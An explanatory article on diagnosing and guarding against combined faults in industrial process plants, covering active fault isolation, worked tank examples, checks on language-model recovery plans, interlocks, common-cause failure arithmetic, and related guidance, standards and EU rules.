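A monitor that only raises alarms has to work with whatever data the controller produces. If it also has some authority over the plant, it can move a valve to find out whether it is jammed, block a dangerous command, or hand control to a simpler system. But if its diagnosis is wrong, its action may cause an accident.

### Choosing inputs that separate faults

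Active diagnosis means choosing a plant's inputs so that faults that would otherwise look alike produce different logs. *Active Fault Isolation for Discrete Event Systems*, by Cao and colleagues, gives a procedure for plants modelled as states and events. A supervisor leaves the plant alone until an ordinary diagnoser is certain that some fault has occurred. After each logged event, it may then force one event, such as opening a valve, or disable others. An engineer works out its decisions in advance:

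1. Start from a set of states the plant could be in, each labelled with a fault type, and list the possible decisions. A forced event must be possible in every state in the set.
2. For each decision, find the new set of candidates after every event the plant could log next. Repeat until no new sets appear.
3. Delete any decision that could leave the plant unable to log another event.
4. Mark as good every set whose candidates all have the same fault type. Then work backwards. A decision is good if every event that could follow it leads to a good set, and a set is good if it has at least one good decision.

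The supervisor can always isolate the fault if and only if every set it might start from is good. In one example, the log is "o2" and either of two faults may have occurred. If the supervisor doesn't intervene, the plant can log "o4, o3, o3, o3" and so on under both faults. If the supervisor forces o3 immediately, the next event is o1 under one fault and o2 under the other.

With ten events to force and ten others to disable, there are up to 11,264 decisions for each set, and the number of sets can grow exponentially with the number of plant states. The procedure keeps the plant running but does not include safety limits, so an engineer would have to delete every decision that could be dangerous under any of the candidate faults.

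Masked faults are a more basic problem. Cao and colleagues prove that the method cannot work if the original plant is not diagnosable, because the supervisor would never start. It would therefore never test for a leak and a sensor drift that cancel each other out. The method's single-fault assumption also excludes this pair.

In their December 2025 paper, Hu and colleagues instead use supervisors that act from the start, disabling events so that ambiguous runs cannot occur. They calculate a supervisor for each component rather than one for the whole plant. Three components with ten states each have up to 1,024 candidate sets of states apiece, whereas the combined plant has up to 1,000 states and 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidate sets. Hu and colleagues leave open whether local supervisors restrict the plant more than a central one would.

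Their main theorem for diagnosis is that the whole plant is diagnosable if the local supervisors do not conflict. This is false without a further assumption. Components C and D from Ponce de León and colleagues are a counterexample. Each is diagnosable alone and so needs no supervisor, but C can keep D waiting forever and hide its fault. The theorem holds if every component must log something within a fixed number of events.

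### A probe on the tank

Suppose the tank with a base of 2 square metres leaks 0.02 cubic metres a minute while its only level sensor drifts upward by 0.01 metres a minute. The metered inflow and outflow are equal, so the reading stays steady. An operator closes the inlet and outlet for ten minutes and measures the depth with a manual gauge at the start and end.

| Condition | Change on the manual gauge | Change in the sensor reading |
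|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0 | 0 |
| Leak | −10 cm | −10 cm |
| Sensor drifts up | 0 | +10 cm |
| Leak, and sensor drifts up | −10 cm | 0 |

Closing the valves is not enough to distinguish the first row from the last, because the sensor reading stays steady in both. The gauge is also needed. The drop in its reading gives the size of the leak, and the difference between the two columns gives the drift.

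Closing the valves still helps because it rules out a faulty flow meter. A meter that overstated the inflow by 0.02 cubic metres a minute would make a healthy tank appear to leak while liquid was flowing, but the tank's level would not change with both valves shut. An outlet valve that did not fully close could also look like a leak, so the operator has to check that the valves are tight.

Smaller leaks take longer probes to detect. If each gauge measurement may be off by 1 centimetre, a fall of 10 centimetres is clear evidence of a leak. A leak a tenth as large would take more than 20 minutes to lower the level by more than the possible error.

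The probe also reduces production and carries some risk. If 12 cubic metres an hour normally pass through the tank, a ten-minute stop reduces throughput by 2 cubic metres. If the inlet valve is jammed open and the operator closes the outlet first, the level rises by 10 centimetres a minute, from 2 metres to the 4-metre limit in 20 minutes. The operator should therefore close the inlet first and confirm that the flow has stopped.

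Since these two faults raise no alarm, someone has to schedule the probe. The leak would drain the tank from 2 metres to empty in 200 minutes, so a daily probe would probably come too late. A second level sensor would cost more to install but would provide the comparison continuously, without stopping the flow.

### Checking an action before it happens

The simplest way to check a proposed action is to compare it with a fixed limit, for example by rejecting any level set point above 3.8 metres. This needs no model and takes almost no time.

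A simulation check starts from the plant's current state, simulates the proposed action, and rejects it if the simulated plant breaks a limit. Both checks can miss harm that builds up over several actions, as happened before the three trips in Alhazmi's experiment.

A trajectory check tracks everything since the last trustworthy measurement. Suppose a tank with a base of 10 square metres starts at 3.8 metres, measured by hand, and its level sensor drifts down by 5 centimetres an hour. To hold the reading at 3.8 metres, the controller lets in an extra 0.5 cubic metres each hour. A simulation that starts from the reading and includes the level control loop predicts a steady 3.8 metres, but the true level reaches 4 metres after four hours. A monitor that adds up the metered flows since the hand measurement would calculate a level of 3.9 metres after two hours and could block further filling.

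If the cause were a leak instead, the same monitor would stop production unnecessarily. Errors also accumulate. At an inflow of 12 cubic metres an hour, a 1% meter error shifts the calculated level by 1.2 centimetres an hour, so someone has to repeat the manual measurement regularly.

### Language models that plan a recovery

Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Action*, tested a system in which language models plan a recovery from a fault and other programs check the plan before it reaches the plant. It works as follows:

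1. A conventional monitoring program detects the fault and passes on its type.
2. A language model chooses a target state and a route to it. It receives the relevant equipment, operating states and limits from a database of the plant.
3. A second language-model agent proposes valve and pump commands or new set points.
4. A simulator runs the proposal with the fault included, and fixed rules check the result against the interlocks, operating limits and recovery time.
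5. If the proposal fails, the system returns the reasons to the language models for another attempt. If no acceptable plan emerges in time, a safety system takes over.

Vyas and colleagues tried this on a simulated mixing unit with four tanks and on-off valves, and on a simulated chemical reactor with three PID loops. They ran each fault ten times with each of two small, inexpensive OpenAI models, which newer models have since overtaken. The table gives the number of successful runs and the average time per run.

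| Plant and fault | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing unit, failed pump | 10 of 10, 36 s | 10 of 10, 39 s |
| Mixing unit, weakened pump | 10 of 10, 34 s | 5 of 10, 33 s |
| Mixing unit, clogging | 10 of 10, 34 s | 10 of 10, 51 s |
| Mixing unit, faulty sensor | 10 of 10, 31 s | 6 of 10, 42 s |
| Mixing unit, leak | 10 of 10, 32 s | 10 of 10, 45 s |
| Reactor, fouled cooling surface | 8 of 10, 51 s | 9 of 10, 43 s |
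| Reactor, weakened pump | 10 of 10, 51 s | 10 of 10, 37 s |
| Reactor, cooling valve stuck nearly shut | 10 of 10, 54 s | 4 of 10, 51 s |

The published totals for the mixing unit are 60 of 60 and 51 of 60, but the five faults account for only 50 runs per model. The other ten may be fault-free runs.

In the mixing unit, GPT-4o-mini always switched on all the equipment it needed. Its mistakes with the weakened pump came from switching on the main pump as well. With the faulty sensor, it often chose a bypass when the normal route was still usable. In the reactor, Vyas and colleagues counted a run as a failure whenever the fallback had to take over after too many rejected proposals, so a failed run was not necessarily dangerous.

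A single call to a language model took about two to three and a half seconds. Database queries, simulation and repeated steps took up the rest of the time. Filling a tank with a base of 10 square metres at 12 cubic metres an hour raises the level by only 2 centimetres a minute, so a minute's delay would usually be acceptable there. Vyas and colleagues rule out the method for processes that need a response within milliseconds.

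These results are good evidence that even small models can plan a recovery when the diagnosis is correct and the simulator already models the fault. They do not show whether the method works for simultaneous faults, because every scenario had one fault and the system was given its location. Vyas and colleagues acknowledge that the simulator can check actions only against faults that engineers have modelled in advance, and that the correct recovery may be unknown for complex combinations of faults.

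### When the simulator shares the controller's mistake

A simulation that assumes a wrong diagnosis cannot correct it. Suppose the reading from the level sensor in the tank with a base of 2 square metres drifts down by 0.01 metres a minute, and the monitor wrongly diagnoses this as a leak of 0.02 cubic metres a minute. The controller proposes adding 0.02 cubic metres a minute to the inflow to compensate. The simulator includes the supposed leak, predicts a steady level and approves the action.

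There is no leak, so the true level rises by 0.01 metres a minute. The sensor drifts down at the same rate, so its reading stays steady, just as the simulator predicted. If the true level was 3 metres at the start, it passes 4 metres after 100 minutes, while every reading makes the recovery look successful.

A safer check simulates the action under every fault set that fits the log, and approves the action only if it is safe in all of them. Here the simulation with a drifting sensor would predict an overflow, so the monitor would reject the extra inflow. Closing the inlet and measuring the level by hand is safe under either explanation and shows which is correct. With ten possible faults and at most three at once, there are 176 possible fault sets, including the one with no faults. If each simulation takes a second, checking them all takes about three minutes.

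The method works only if the true fault set is on the list and the simulator's physics is accurate. Vyas and colleagues tested it on simulated plants and assumed that the simulator represented them well, so their success rates do not measure the effect of simulator errors.

### Falling back to conventional control and interlocks

A monitor that detects that a learned controller may be unreliable can hand the plant back to ordinary PID loops or trigger an interlock. Whether this helps depends on which components the fallback shares with the controller. The table lists three ways to stop the tank from overfilling.

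| Problem | PID loop with the same sensor and valve | Interlock with its own sensor but the same valve | Interlock with its own sensor and valve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller errs | works | works | works |
| Level sensor reads low | fails | works | works |
| Inlet valve jams open | fails | fails | works |
| Sensor reads low and valve jams open | fails | fails | works |

Conventional control can replace a bad controller but can't correct a bad sensor. It also has to be ready to run, so engineers must keep its settings up to date and operators must stay in practice. An interlock needs no diagnosis because it acts on the level, whatever the cause. This makes it especially valuable when several faults are present, provided that none of them disables the interlock.

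Engineers describe the reliability of such protection by its probability of failing on demand, meaning when the plant needs it. Suppose two protective channels each fail on 1 demand in 1,000. If their failures are independent, both fail on about one demand in a million. Now suppose 5% of each channel's failures have a cause that disables both, as poor management did at Buncefield. With p = 0.001 and a shared fraction β = 0.05, the probability that both fail is approximately

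βp + ((1 − β)p)² = 0.00005 + 0.0000009,

or about 5 in 100,000. The shared causes make a double failure about 50 times as likely.

Almost all of the remaining risk comes from the first term. A third channel would hardly help if the same causes disabled it too, but cutting the fraction of failures with shared causes from 5% to 1% would reduce the risk to about 1 in 90,000. If an AI monitor and an interlock used the same level sensor, and that sensor caused a quarter of each one's failures, both would fail on about 1 demand in 4,000.

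How often protection fails also depends on how often it is needed. If it fails on 5 demands in 100,000 and a demand occurs once every ten years, the expected rate is one failure in 200,000 years. If a learned controller ran closer to the limits and caused ten demands a year, the expected rate for the same protection would rise to one failure in 2,000 years.

### What government agencies recommend

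In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies from seven countries, including the United States, published voluntary guidance on AI in industrial control. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) covers four measures that bear directly on monitors:

- **Logging.** Operators should record the inputs and outputs of every AI component, with timestamps, so that investigators can trace its decisions. The log should identify the AI separately from human users and other machines.
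- **Safe operating bounds.** Operators should define a known good state or thresholds for safe behaviour, and use them to detect changes in the model or the plant. They should also know how false alarms compare in number with real faults.
- **Human intervention points.** Where AI updates the control logic, a safety threshold, a reading from an alternative sensor or a change of state should prompt a person to step in. The agencies advise limiting AI's active control without a human in the loop.
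- **Reversion.** AI-enabled processes need a way to return to conventional automation or manual control, and operators should set the thresholds for doing so in advance. Their emergency procedures should explain how to bypass or replace the AI.

The agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these plants. Vyas and colleagues' system partly follows this advice, because fixed rules make the final check on every proposal. But the models still generate the proposals, and the check depends on a diagnosis that may be wrong.

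The advice on logging and alternative sensors would help investigators tell a controller error from a sensor fault. CISA and its partners also warn of cascading failures but give no method for diagnosing several faults at once.

### Standards and law on learned functions

IEC 61511 is the main international standard for interlocks and similar protection in the process industry. In February, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2026) issued a collection of the standard's parts that still contained the 2016 requirements with a 2017 amendment. These requirements predate the current use of learned controllers, but the standard's approach of separate protective layers also applies to these controllers.

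Its parent standard, IEC 61508, covers safety-related electronic systems in general and is under revision. According to BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, the draft third edition sorts AI software into classes. Class I is AI that engineers can develop and review under existing safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, and the draft covers it only together with a new specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. The draft does not cover class III software, for which no adequate methods are known. The 61508 Association expects the new edition in early 2027, according to its *Standards Development*.

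That specification builds on the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), which covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect AI-controlled equipment, and AI used to design safety functions. An interlock guarding a learned controller belongs to the second case. The report offers guidance, whereas the specification will set requirements for all three cases, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards institute DIN. The specification's third part, which contains examples, was still a committee draft when ISO/IEC closed comments on it in April 2026.

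New EU machinery rules apply from 20 January 2027, according to EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) defines machinery mainly as powered assemblies with at least one moving part, so it covers a pump but not a storage tank by itself. Software can count as a safety component if its purpose is to perform a safety function and it is sold separately.

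A summary from the European Parliament lists six categories that need assessment by an outside body. They include safety components that use machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", and machinery with such systems built in. The regulation does not define "self-evolving". Intertek (2025), a testing company, notes that the term might cover only systems that keep learning after installation, or also the far more common ones that learn only beforehand. On either reading, these two categories concern learned safety functions, so a learned controller that only runs production would fall outside them if separate conventional logic provided the protection.

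The EU's AI Act would have added requirements for AI safety components in machinery. In May 2026, negotiators agreed not to apply the Act directly to machinery (Mondaq, *EU AI Act Omnibus*), and the Council gave its final approval in June (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The European Commission has until August 2028 to add AI safeguards to the machinery rules instead. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* criticises the gap in the meantime.

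None of the published scopes of these standards mentions identifying several faults at once. The standards come closest when they address common causes of failure. IEC 61511 requires designers to assess whether protective layers could fail together, and the draft second part of IEC 61508 adds requirements on common-cause failures. IEC 61511 also sets a minimum hardware fault tolerance, the number of dangerous faults that a safety function must withstand. These requirements help keep protection working when several components fail, but a plant could meet them all and still be unable to tell whether it has a leak, a drifting sensor or both.
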